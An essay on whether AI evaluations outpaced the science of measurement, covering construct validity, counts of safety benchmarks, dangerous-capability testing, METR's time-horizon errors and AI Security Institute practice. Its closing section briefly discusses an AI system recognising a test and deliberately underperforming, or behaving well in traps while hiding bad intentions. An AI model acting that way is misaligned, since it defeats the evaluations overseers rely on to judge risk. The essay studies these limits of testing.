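# Whether AI evaluations multiplied faster than the science of measuring with them

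## What AI evaluations are and how their number grew after 2023

An AI evaluation is a procedure that runs an AI model on tasks and scores the results to support a claim about the model. The claim may be about what the model can do, such as write working software, or how it behaves, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime. Developers publish evaluation results when they release a model, researchers use them to compare methods, and governments have begun to consult them when judging how much risk a model poses. Most current evaluations test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text in reply to text and can increasingly operate other software.

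The number of these tests grew quickly after 2023. Critics say researchers produced them faster than they learned whether the scores mean what people think they mean. Others reply that imperfect tests were worth having, or that even good measurement could not have supported the conclusions people drew.

### From a task to a claim

One example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems from 2021. A similar problem might read: "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 30 rolls and divides the rest equally among 3 neighbours. How many does each neighbour get?" The evaluator sends the question to the model, which writes out some working and an answer. A short program then extracts the final number and compares it with the stored answer, a scoring rule that researchers call exact match. The model earns one point for a 6 and nothing for any other answer. Its score is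 the share of problems on which it earns the point.

By itself, a benchmark score of 90% shows only that this model, with this prompt, produced the stored answer to nine in ten of these questions. People usually want to make a larger claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, separates the steps involved: a phenomenon of interest (which psychologists call the construct), a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is exact match.

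Each step can fail separately. The word problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model may lose points for mistakes unrelated to its reasoning, which is why GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator. Scoring can also go wrong. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), a press release about the same review, describes a model that solves a logic puzzle but breaks a complicated rule about the answer's format, and so looks worse than it is. Finally, a reader may extend the claim from school mathematics to "logical reasoning" in general without further evidence.

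A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A capability benchmark, such as GSM8K, measures how well a model does something, and a higher score is better. A safety benchmark measures how far a model avoids causing harm. It might consist of several hundred harmful requests, with the share that the model refuses as its score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two kinds differ in more than subject matter, because a safety score contains a judgement about what is harmful, and harm depends on who uses the system and where. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is more capable than its much older GPT-2 but may be less safe, since GPT-2 could not produce a usable weapon design.

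Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could contribute to severe harm, for example in biology, cyber attack or autonomous action. They fall between capability and safety testing because they measure a capability, but a high score is bad news. Some are ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks. Others are uplift studies, in which experimenters compare people who have an AI model with people who do not on the same task. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024), an essay from an organisation that tests AI models, points out that evaluators often want an upper bound on what a model can do, which average performance does not give them. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's best performance, an effort the field calls elicitation.

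### Validity and reliability

Construct validity comes from psychology. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, for attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or a personality trait. An anxiety test can't be checked against a more accurate standard, the way a ruler can, so they proposed that the tester use theory to predict how the attribute should behave (which other traits go with it, which situations raise it, what people who have more of it will do) and then check whether the scores fit those predictions. On this view, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, and it grows or shrinks as evidence comes in. Bean and colleagues define construct validity almost the same way for AI, as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for a claim about the target phenomenon.

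Several narrower kinds of validity contribute to it. *Content validity* is how well the items cover all the important aspects of the construct. A mathematics benchmark built from a school competition that forbids calculators has incomplete coverage, because the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so it doesn't test how well a model handles large ones. *Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts later performance. A coding benchmark has it if the models that score higher go on to fix more faults in real companies' software. *Ecological validity* is how closely the test resembles the setting in which people will use the model. Multiple-choice questions from a medical exam have little of it as a test of doctoring, because doctors have to come up with the possible diagnoses themselves.

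The last two kinds of validity concern how a test relates to other tests. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same construct agree, so two benchmarks of harmlessness should rank the same ten models in roughly the same order. *Discriminant validity* means that scores on tests of different constructs do not track each other too closely. If scores on a harmlessness benchmark rose and fell exactly with scores on a general-knowledge benchmark, they would give no reason to think the two benchmarks measured different things.

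A test is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when someone repeats it, rescores it or runs it on fresh items of the same kind. This is hard to achieve with language models because small changes in formatting can alter their scores. Apollo Research cites a report by the AI developer Anthropic that changing the labels of the answer options from (A) to [A], or adding a space before the answer, could move accuracy by about five percentage points. Another group, which tested several open-source models with a few worked examples in each prompt, found differences of up to 76 points from small formatting changes.

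A reliable test may still be invalid. Suppose a safety benchmark counts any answer containing the words "I'm sorry" as a refusal. It will give the same score every time it is run on the same answers, but it will also count an answer that apologises and then explains how to build a bomb as a refusal. An unreliable test cannot be very informative about anything, because much of the difference between two scores is noise. Yu and colleagues borrow a related distinction from the physical sciences between precision, the stability of repeated measurements, and accuracy, their closeness to the true value. Anyone can check a thermometer against freezing water, but safety scores have no comparable fixed point, so more statistical care will improve their precision but may not improve their accuracy.

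### How many tests there are

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) offer the clearest yearly series in *SafetyPrompts*. They looked for publicly downloadable text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. They began with a list of 44, added 51 that other researchers suggested, and found 49 more by following references in the accompanying papers.

| Period | New safety datasets | Running total |
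|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 9 | 9 |
| 2021 | 16 | 25 |
| 2022 | 17 | 42 |
| 2023 | 43 | 85 |
| 2024 (to 17 December) | 59 | 144 |

About 71% of the 144 datasets date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers built 112 of the 144 for evaluation alone, and the rest serve at least partly for other purposes, such as training. Ten of the 43 datasets from 2023 took some or all of their material from older datasets, as did 34 of the 59 from 2024. The number of datasets with wholly new material therefore fell from 33 to 25, even though more datasets came out in 2024. Röttger and colleagues read the reuse as a sign of growing maturity, which may be right.

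The review by Bean and colleagues covers benchmarks of every kind, and safety is a small part of it. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024, and found 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. Only 14 of those came from 2018 and 2019. After screening, they kept 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and the number rose markedly each year. The reviewers acknowledge that part of the rise reflects the general growth in published papers and changes in vocabulary, since a keyword search finds fewer relevant papers from years when authors used other words. Their count also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

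*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks with counts that run into 2026, shows the number of new benchmarks rising by 307% in 2023, then falling by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. This contradicts the table above, where the annual number rises by 37% in 2024. Röttger and colleagues had also thought it very likely that 2025 would set another record. The two projects compiled their lists differently, and either could be misleading about recent years. A catalogue tends to miss new work that few people have cited yet, which would produce an apparent decline at the end of almost any series. A real slowdown, however, would fit the fall in wholly original datasets. The sources agree about 2023, and the total number of tests still grows when fewer are added each year.

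Other reviews confirm that there are many benchmarks but do not establish how fast their number has grown recently. Yu and colleagues analysed 210 safety benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists 40 from April 2023 to March 2026, but it covers only tests of the safety of AI agents, meaning models that can use tools, run code or act in some environment. These totals overlap, so adding them would count many benchmarks twice.

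### Where the dangerous-capability work came from

Public datasets and dangerous-capability evaluations grew for partly different reasons. Röttger and colleagues link the rise in safety datasets to the public interest that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Universities and non-profit organisations produced 69 of the 144 datasets without company co-authors, while companies alone produced 30. Dangerous-capability testing owes more to a small group of AI developers and to governments. Testers often keep these tasks private, so the counts above include little of this work.

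In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, some from rival developers, published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, an early statement of the programme. They argued that developers needed to know whether a powerful model was capable of extreme harm and whether it was inclined to cause it. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities would address the first question and evaluations of alignment the second. The results were to inform decisions about whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, how tightly to secure it and what to tell outsiders.

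Companies then made evaluations part of their safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under all three, the developer describes a level of capability at which a model would become seriously dangerous, runs evaluations to see whether the model has reached it, and promises stronger safeguards if it has. Apollo Research observed in January 2024 that many such policies already relied on evaluations and that future laws might tie risk thresholds to specific tests. It worried about what would happen if a company had to withhold a profitable model because of an evaluation and contested the result in court.

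Governments set up their own testing bodies in the same period. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. In November 2023, around its Bletchley Park summit, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). The United States announced a similar institute the same week. Legislation also added to the demand for evaluations. The Oxford Internet Institute notes that the European Union's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks".

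Funders then offered outside researchers money to develop evaluations. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks, and in July 2024 Anthropic offered to fund evaluations by third parties. It is hard to say how many tests resulted from any one of these causes, since the policies, institutes and grants all appeared within about a year of one another.

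### "Outpacing" as a testable claim

The complaint that AI evaluations outpaced the science behind them is testable if stated in numbers. One reasonable version is that the number of tests rises each year while the share with evidence of validity does not.

Suppose researchers publish 20 benchmarks in one year and have such evidence for 8 of them, then publish 100 two years later and have it for 40. The number of validated benchmarks has grown fivefold, but the share is still 40%, and the number of unchecked benchmarks has risen from 12 to 60, which would count as outpacing. If the evidence covered 70 of the 100, the claim would be false, even though the number of unchecked benchmarks would have risen from 12 to 30.

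The answer depends on what counts as evidence. A lenient standard would accept any paper that discusses the validity of its benchmark, which Bean and colleagues recorded by year of publication. A stricter standard would require data, such as a correlation with other tests of the same construct or a successful prediction of performance outside the test. The two standards could easily give opposite answers, because a paper can include a paragraph on validity without any new experiments. Under the stricter standard, a fair comparison would also look at each year's benchmarks at the same interval after publication, because evidence that a score predicts later performance takes time to collect.

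Which tests people rely on also matters. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* places only 7 of its 195 benchmarks in its "Popular" tier. If those 7 were well validated, neglect of the other 188 might do little harm to anyone's decisions, but if they were not, a high share of validated tests across the whole catalogue would offer little reassurance. The share is therefore worth calculating twice, once for all tests and once for those that developers and regulators use.

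## The case that measurement was neglected

Critics were complaining before ChatGPT that AI researchers build tests without asking what the tests measure. The complaint combines several charges, each of which could be true without the others. Some critics say that researchers draw broader conclusions than any fixed set of questions could support. Others say that researchers write the questions before deciding what they want to measure, or that AI testing lacks the routine checks that other industries apply to aircraft and medicines.

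### Conclusions too broad for the test

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that researchers were treating certain benchmarks as if a finite collection of tasks could stand for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" as a whole. They compared these benchmarks to the museum in the Sesame Street book that gave the paper its title. The museum claims to hold everything in the world, but when the puppet Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else", he finds himself outside.

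Early benchmarks had narrower aims. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted the common task framework, with support from the American defence research agency DARPA. Competitors trained their systems on the same public data, and a referee scored them. Because the job was specific, validity depended mainly on whether the data resembled the real job.

GLUE, a set of English-language tasks from 2018, was meant to measure more than those tasks, as its full name, General Language Understanding Evaluation, suggests. Its creators gathered 30 proposals from colleagues, then dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing, awkward formats or too little room for models to improve. The eight or nine tasks that remained barely tested negation or how context changes meaning. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also fell short of its aim. One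 of its creators called it an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", but 45% of its images came from the United States and about 1% from China. Companies then made even broader claims. In 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had passed human performance on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, and called this a milestone toward general AI.

Taken literally, the museum argument would also rule out driving tests, which are finite too. Examiners still use them to predict how people will drive on unfamiliar roads, and that inference is reasonable because they test manoeuvres that matter on most roads. Raji and colleagues make a stronger point when they complain that nobody chose GLUE's tasks by reference to a theory of language understanding, so there is no reason to expect success on them to carry over to other tasks. They did not deny that benchmarks are useful, but they wanted researchers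 to tie each one to a concrete task and to study broader abilities by other means, such as audits and error analysis.

The problem gets harder as models become more general. Suppose a task can vary in ten ways, with five settings for each. That gives 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, kinds of instance, and an evaluator can try only a few of them. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, suggests measuring how performance changes with difficulty. A model that solves 80% of a set of mazes may be good at mazes, or the mazes may have been easy. If the evaluator finds that the model reliably solves mazes up to 20 squares wide and fails on larger ones, the result no longer depends on which mazes were in the set, and it supports a prediction about new ones. Burden admits that this takes much more work, because the evaluator needs to understand what makes an instance hard.

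### From a concept to a score

A test can also go wrong before anyone writes a question, if its designers never settled what they meant to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is common in machine learning. They recommend a procedure that social scientists use for contested ideas such as democracy and media bias, which they adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. It has four levels:

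- The *background concept* is everything that people might mean by a term.
- The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, tied to things that an observer could record.
- The *measurement instrument* is the procedure that turns observations into numbers, including instructions for annotators and scoring rules.
- The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. Suppose a company wants to know how much of it a chatbot produces. The background concept covers every social group and every sense of "demean", so the team has to narrow it. It might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and define demeaning text as text that dehumanises or offends them or threatens their sense of security or dignity. Nobody could count such text consistently from that definition, so the team draws on research in sociolinguistics and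 social psychology to list patterns that a reader can recognise, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an *indicator*, a variable equal to the number of times the pattern occurs in a reply. The reply's score is the sum of its indicators, and the concept is then fully systematised.

The team builds the instrument only at this point. It decides whether to hire sociolinguists, members of the three groups or cheaper crowdworkers, writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and runs pilot studies to see where the annotators disagree. It also chooses which replies to score. Say it draws 1,000 at random from a month of ordinary use, and the annotators find eight animal comparisons, three object comparisons and one disease comparison, or 12 demeaning patterns per 1,000 replies. That figure describes ordinary use and would poorly predict what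 happens when users try to provoke the chatbot.

The team then looks for faults in its own result, a step Wallach and colleagues call interrogation. A colleague may notice that the list of patterns leaves out slurs. Disabled people may point out that it also leaves out calling them "inspirational". Those are faults in the definition, and more accurate annotators would not fix them. If a software bug left the disease comparison out of the total, giving 11, the fault would be in the instrument. To check discriminant validity, the team could count replies that are merely hostile. Almost identical scores would suggest that the instrument detects hostility in general. The team could also question adding up the scores, because this gives two mild comparisons a worse score than one vicious one.

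Separating the levels lets people without technical training debate the definition, which they can't easily do when it exists only inside a scoring program. It also shows what many AI benchmarks lack. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, give a general definition of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers to apply it, so the crowdworkers have to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts. Mathematics benchmarks share a label but start from different ideas. The MATH paper refers to problem-solving ability, while the FrontierMath paper refers to contributions to mathematical research.

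In an earlier version of the argument, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), Wallach and colleagues wrote that practitioners appear to go straight from background concept to measurement instrument with "little to no" explicit systematisation. Their 2025 paper grants that most mathematics benchmarks show some systematisation, though it is incomplete. These examples show that benchmark designers often leave important choices unstated. Wallach and colleagues do not compare evaluations built with and without the full procedure, so they do not show how much difference it would make. They also warn that better measurements will not automatically produce better policy.

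### Comparisons with other industries

Apollo Research said in its January 2024 essay that AI evaluations offered nothing like the assurance that testing provides in other industries. Manufacturers bend shoes repeatedly to see when the material wears out, and aircraft makers test parts for fatigue across a range of temperatures and humidity. Apollo Research compared AI evaluations to the early days of flight, when pioneers were mostly trying to get off the ground reliably. In its account, aviation spent roughly 1920 to 1950 agreeing on basic norms, and had detailed rules backed by statistics only after about 1960. A mature science of evaluations would be able to state how much of the range of possible inputs a test covered, and perhaps guarantee that a bad outcome has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in normal use.

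To support the last of these claims with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble normal use. Before a model's release, few evaluators know what normal use will look like.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji et al., 2025), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, puts more weight on what happens after release. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects because trials miss some of them. An American database of such reports helped doctors discover that COVID-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation, and health authorities then adjusted their dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Car regulators changed what they measured. They began with drivers' mistakes, then measured how well a car protects its occupants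 in a crash, and in Europe later added the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

An AI equivalent might start with a benchmark that checks whether a model's code runs. If monitoring then showed that the code usually works but that users misunderstand and misapply it, the benchmark's designers could add a readability test. Such feedback requires data on how people use the systems, which evaluators seldom collect. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count, up to December 2023, in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. They contrast the slow refinement of a science with the practice of quickly producing fixed benchmarks that researchers expect to be much less useful within months.

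Comparisons with aircraft are limited because engineers can list the speeds, loads and temperatures that an aircraft will meet, and pilots stay within them. There is no such list for a general-purpose chatbot, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge when they describe these systems as deliberately open-ended. Mature industries can also get testing badly wrong. Gal (2024) used Volkswagen as an example in his own call for better methods, *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*. The company's cars switched to a cleaner mode during laboratory emissions tests, but on the road they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American limit.

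A field can be immature without being negligent. Aviation took half a century to reach the standard that Apollo Research admires, and dangerous-capability evaluations of language models were barely a year old when Apollo wrote. The gap would count as neglect only if evaluators could have used better methods and did not.

### Whether the science already existed

The writers of AI Evaluation Digest, a monthly newsletter, replied to Apollo Research in their February 2024 issue. They applauded the initiative and supported its overall message, but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". On this view, a science of evaluation already existed and newcomers were rebuilding it.

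A good deal of work on measurement predated Apollo Research's call for a new science. Psychologists had been working on construct validity since the 1950s. Within AI, José Hernández-Orallo had distinguished performance from ability by 2017, and Burden's proposal builds on his work. In November 2023 Schellaert, Orallo and colleagues (2023) told readers of the AI Evaluation Digest about a position paper on applying psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, to AI. The newsletter's December issue, a month before Apollo Research's call, described cognitive and capability-oriented evaluations as "now commonplace". Apollo Research had itself credited researchers on fairness and bias with years of work on audits and reporting standards. Its claim that evaluation was immature applied mainly to tests of dangerous capabilities.

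The older methods have to be adapted for AI systems, however. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on an intelligence test because it can't read. The test is well validated, but only for people. Wallach and colleagues likewise warn against giving AI systems competency tests designed for humans and interpreting the scores in the usual way. An evaluator in 2023 could have borrowed the general method (define the concept, compare several measures, check predictions) but would still have had to build and validate a test of, say, whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. The charge of neglect is therefore stronger against benchmarks of reasoning or bias, whose designers had decades of relevant work to draw on.

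### Why validation might have lagged

If the methods were available, something must have kept people from using them. A common explanation is that researchers can publish a new benchmark but not a check of an old one. The first part, that new benchmarks can be published, is well supported. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021, and the hundreds of benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed all came from leading conferences.

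The claim that journals and conferences turn away people who check benchmarks is mostly conjecture. Raji and colleagues cite research on how little credit the field gives to work on data, and a 1995 complaint by the computer scientist Lorenza Saitta that benchmark competitions let people publish "dull papers" reporting small gains. But Saitta was criticising people who use benchmarks to promote algorithms, not how the field treats people who check them. There are also counterexamples. An audit that found serious flaws in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs appeared in 2021 at the main conference in computational linguistics, and the critique by Raji and colleagues appeared in the NeurIPS benchmark track. Comparing acceptance rates for new benchmarks and validation studies would help settle the point, but none of these critics does so.

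Another proposed cause is that evaluations are easy to start. In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo worried that much of the work followed the pattern "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done." He called evaluations an unusually easy type of research to start, and thought this obscured how hard they are to do well. He presented this as a concern and gave no data. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) gives the idea some support, noting that people now need less technical expertise to use the best models, which has let psychologists, economists and others join in.

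Differences in time and money also support this case. A researcher could once run GLUE on a laptop within a few hours, and a small benchmark of a few hundred questions is still cheap. Checking whether its scores predict anything about real use may require months of observing people. Broad comparisons are expensive too. According to Weidinger and colleagues, running HELM, a large suite of tests from Stanford, once on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours on specialised chips. These differences don't show what motivated any particular researcher, but they make it likely that small tests would multiply faster than checks that need more time and money.

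The evidence is weakest for the idea that funders and companies wanted results quickly. The timing is consistent with it, since the safety policies, institutes and grants appeared close together. Companies also had commercial uses for scores. Raji and colleagues recall that Baidu cheated on ImageNet to make its products look better, but this shows that a company wanted high scores, not that there was pressure to skip validation. At least one funder, Open Philanthropy, saw the problem and has written that capability evaluations "are not on track for the role they are expected to play".

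Validation might have lagged even with perfect incentives. Samuel Bowman and George Dahl, whom Raji and colleagues quote, knew of "no simple test" for whether a benchmark is valid. If a benchmark stays useful for a year and a study of its predictive validity takes two, researchers will have moved to another benchmark before the study is finished. The critics' own account of how fast benchmarks become obsolete supports this explanation.

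### What the critics predict

These arguments can be tested against evidence. If Wallach and colleagues are right, a review of benchmark papers should find many that never clearly define their target and few that give evidence of validity. Benchmarks with the same label should often disagree about which models are better, and scores should vary with irrelevant factors. They cite an early example in which models' success at arithmetic depended on how often particular numbers appeared in their training data. If Apollo Research is right, many published results would change when someone altered the prompts, reran the test or tried harder to bring out the model's abilities.

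Burden makes the most practically important prediction, that flawed evaluations will create undue confidence and lead companies to release systems into settings where they cause harm. To confirm this, a critic would have to find decisions that relied on a weak evaluation and would have gone differently with a better one. Finding unclear definitions would not be enough, because a poorly described benchmark might still predict real performance well.

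Ngo expects the quality of evaluations to be heavy-tailed, as in most sciences, with a few far better than the rest. If so, a low share of validated tests across the field would be normal and would not by itself show neglect.

The explanations for the lag can also be tested against each other. If the lag exists only because the field was young, the share of new tests with evidence of validity should rise as evaluators gain experience. If it exists because publication and funding reward new tests over checked ones, that share should stay low, however many people join the field, until conferences, funders or regulators require that evidence.

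## Two replies: imperfect tests are useful, and better tests would not be enough

The critics assume that unvalidated tests mislead people and that better measurement would make the results trustworthy. Researchers at METR (a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do), the AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind have defended imperfect tests, mostly while explaining their own work. They admit many of the faults the critics describe but think the results are informative enough to act on. Other writers doubt that better measurement would help much, because they think no test of a model could show that it is safe.

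### What a success proves

The simplest defence of imperfect tests is that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a test computer can break into at least that computer, even if the testers never defined "hacking ability" properly. Barnett and Thiergart are otherwise sceptical of evaluations in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), but they write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" the capability. They cite Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose 2024 dangerous-capability evaluations divided some long tasks into milestones. Testers can then set a lower bound even when a model fails the whole task, for example if it completes four steps of a six-step attack.

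This is enough for some decisions. A developer doesn't need a theory of hacking to know that it has to protect against whatever its model has already done.

Generalising from the task is difficult. If a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, Barnett and Thiergart expect it to do about as well on other questions from the same set. But the problems real attackers face don't come from that set, and a model might do better or worse on them.

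The success also has to be genuine. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options will be right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer doesn't show that it knew the answer. The AI Security Institute often uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must find an item hidden in a target computer system and is unlikely to succeed by luck. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also warns that scores can overstate ability if testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring. The institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. A lower bound can therefore hold even if the definition is vague or the tasks are unrepresentative, but not if the scoring is bad or the answers have leaked.

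### Trends from a biased test

A test that always errs by the same proportion can still measure growth correctly. METR relies on this argument for its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. It added that if the absolute measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which models reached a given level would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take about 23 months at that rate.

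The argument depends on the error staying the same as models improve. Suppose a model's true horizon is 10 minutes and doubles every seven months, and two faulty tests measure it. One test always reads 20% too high. The other starts out reading 20% too low and drifts until it reads 20% too high.

| Month | True horizon (minutes) | Constant error | Drifting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
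| 7 | 20 | 24 | 18 |
| 14 | 40 | 48 | 42 |
| 21 | 80 | 96 | 96 |
| Apparent doubling time | 7 months | 7 months | 5.9 months |

The two tests agree about the newest model but give different forecasts of when the horizon will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The test with the constant error gives a date two months too early, while the one with the drifting error is more than nine months too early, even though its measurements were never off by more than 20%.

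METR's time horizon estimates contained an error that affected newer models more than older ones. To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, a year after METR published its first horizons, the calculation included a penalty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the penalty made every curve slightly too flat. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which would make progress look faster than it was. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

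Other sources of error also grow as models approach the limit of METR's tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. The analyst who described the mistake altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the estimate because there were no very long tasks to constrain the other end. The same change made little difference to other models. The analyst also tried many reasonable alternatives to METR's method. Most lowered the estimates for recent models but kept them within the wide published margins of error.

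Drift matters less over a longer span. In the table, the true horizon grows only eightfold. If it grew 10,000-fold, the same drift would make a doubling time of seven months look like 6.7 months. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original study's main authors, makes a similar defence, pointing out that the lengths of METR's tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000. It says the long-run slope always mattered more than any single model's horizon, and that the team did "the least work we could" to get a sufficiently robust result because designing tasks and timing people on them was so expensive.

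The defence is much weaker for recent changes in the trend. The same author concedes that METR estimated the lengths of most of its longer tasks without timing anyone, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort how much progress appears to have accelerated in 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, counts only 14 tasks with estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models advanced that year. METR's data can therefore support the claim that horizons grew very quickly over six years, but they give much less support to a claim that growth sped up in a particular year. METR's author also sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

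Government testers also rely on trends. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. If testers also got better at prompting models and giving them tools during that period, some of the increase would be due to better testing methods rather than better models. The institute's staff had already listed how much effort to spend on each model, and how that affects comparisons, as a key question.

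### Acting and learning before the science is ready

The AI Security Institute does not claim that its tests can certify a model as safe. *Early lessons*, written by its staff, called the science "too nascent" for that. In *Our First Year*, the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, said that the tests were not "government safety certificates". The institute had evaluated 16 models by then, and they thought the results gave governments an empirical basis for deciding whether, when and how to intervene.

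One way to use a weak test is to let it decide where to look harder. The institute described a pilot system with three tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days and cover many subjects, but with low accuracy.
- If they show a relevant jump in ability, testers spend one or two weeks trying to bring out more of it by hand and examining individual successes and failures.
- If those results are also worrying, experts probe the model for several weeks, and the institute may run an uplift study.

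Under this system, a false alarm from the automated tests leads to some extra work, but a missed danger is much worse because nobody goes on to run the better tests. The system's value therefore depends on how well results from one tier predict those from the next, which the institute called an open scientific question.

Its staff also argued that evaluators learn by running evaluations. For example, they found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was weak evidence about its ability in the others. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give a further reason for not waiting in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They think it plausible that very powerful AI will exist by 2030. Methods with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready by then, so they prefer methods that developers can use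 sooner, "with rough edges", and improve through testing. They assume that general capabilities will not jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research effort. If capabilities did jump, developers might first discover a flaw in a model that is already dangerous.

The argument that people learn from imperfect tests is strong when organisations rerun and correct the same tests. METR, for instance, found and explained its own modelling error. The argument is weak when designers publish a benchmark once and never revisit it, because they may never discover its flaws. So the growth in the number of tests is not evidence that the field learned at the same rate.

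### What testing might never show

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that evaluations set lower bounds on a system's capabilities, improve scientific understanding and give governments something concrete to coordinate around. They deny that evaluations can be the main evidence that a system is safe. They distinguish existing models from future ones, and harm that people cause with AI from harm that an AI system causes by acting on its own. The table combines their argument with the assumptions they list in a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024).

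| | People misuse the system | The system acts harmfully on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model | Testing could assess the risk in principle, if evaluators find dangers better than attackers do. Current testing falls short. | Nobody knows how to justify the claim that testers have found everything the system can do, or how it would behave in new situations. |
| Future model | Testers can't rely on warning signs appearing first, though thorough tests before release might still catch the danger. | Testers can't rely on warning signs, and tests after training may come too late. |

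When evaluators test for misuse, the opponents they have to beat are clearly attackers. They can give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model or its developer releases it openly, so the safety claim also depends on computer security. A government with secret expertise may still outmatch the evaluators.

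When a system acts on its own, evaluators have no human opponent to compare themselves with. The system might find methods that no person would think of, or recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Testers sometimes set traps that appear to give the system a chance to cause harm unseen. Barnett and Thiergart point out that although a trap can reveal bad intentions, good behaviour in one doesn't prove good intentions, since the system may have noticed the trap.

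Predicting what future models will be able to do requires the further assumption that milder abilities, called precursors, will appear before the dangerous ones. Developers test for precursors and plan to stop or add safeguards when they find them. This fails if the gap between the two is shorter than the time between tests, or if a third factor, such as a general improvement in reasoning, produces both abilities together.

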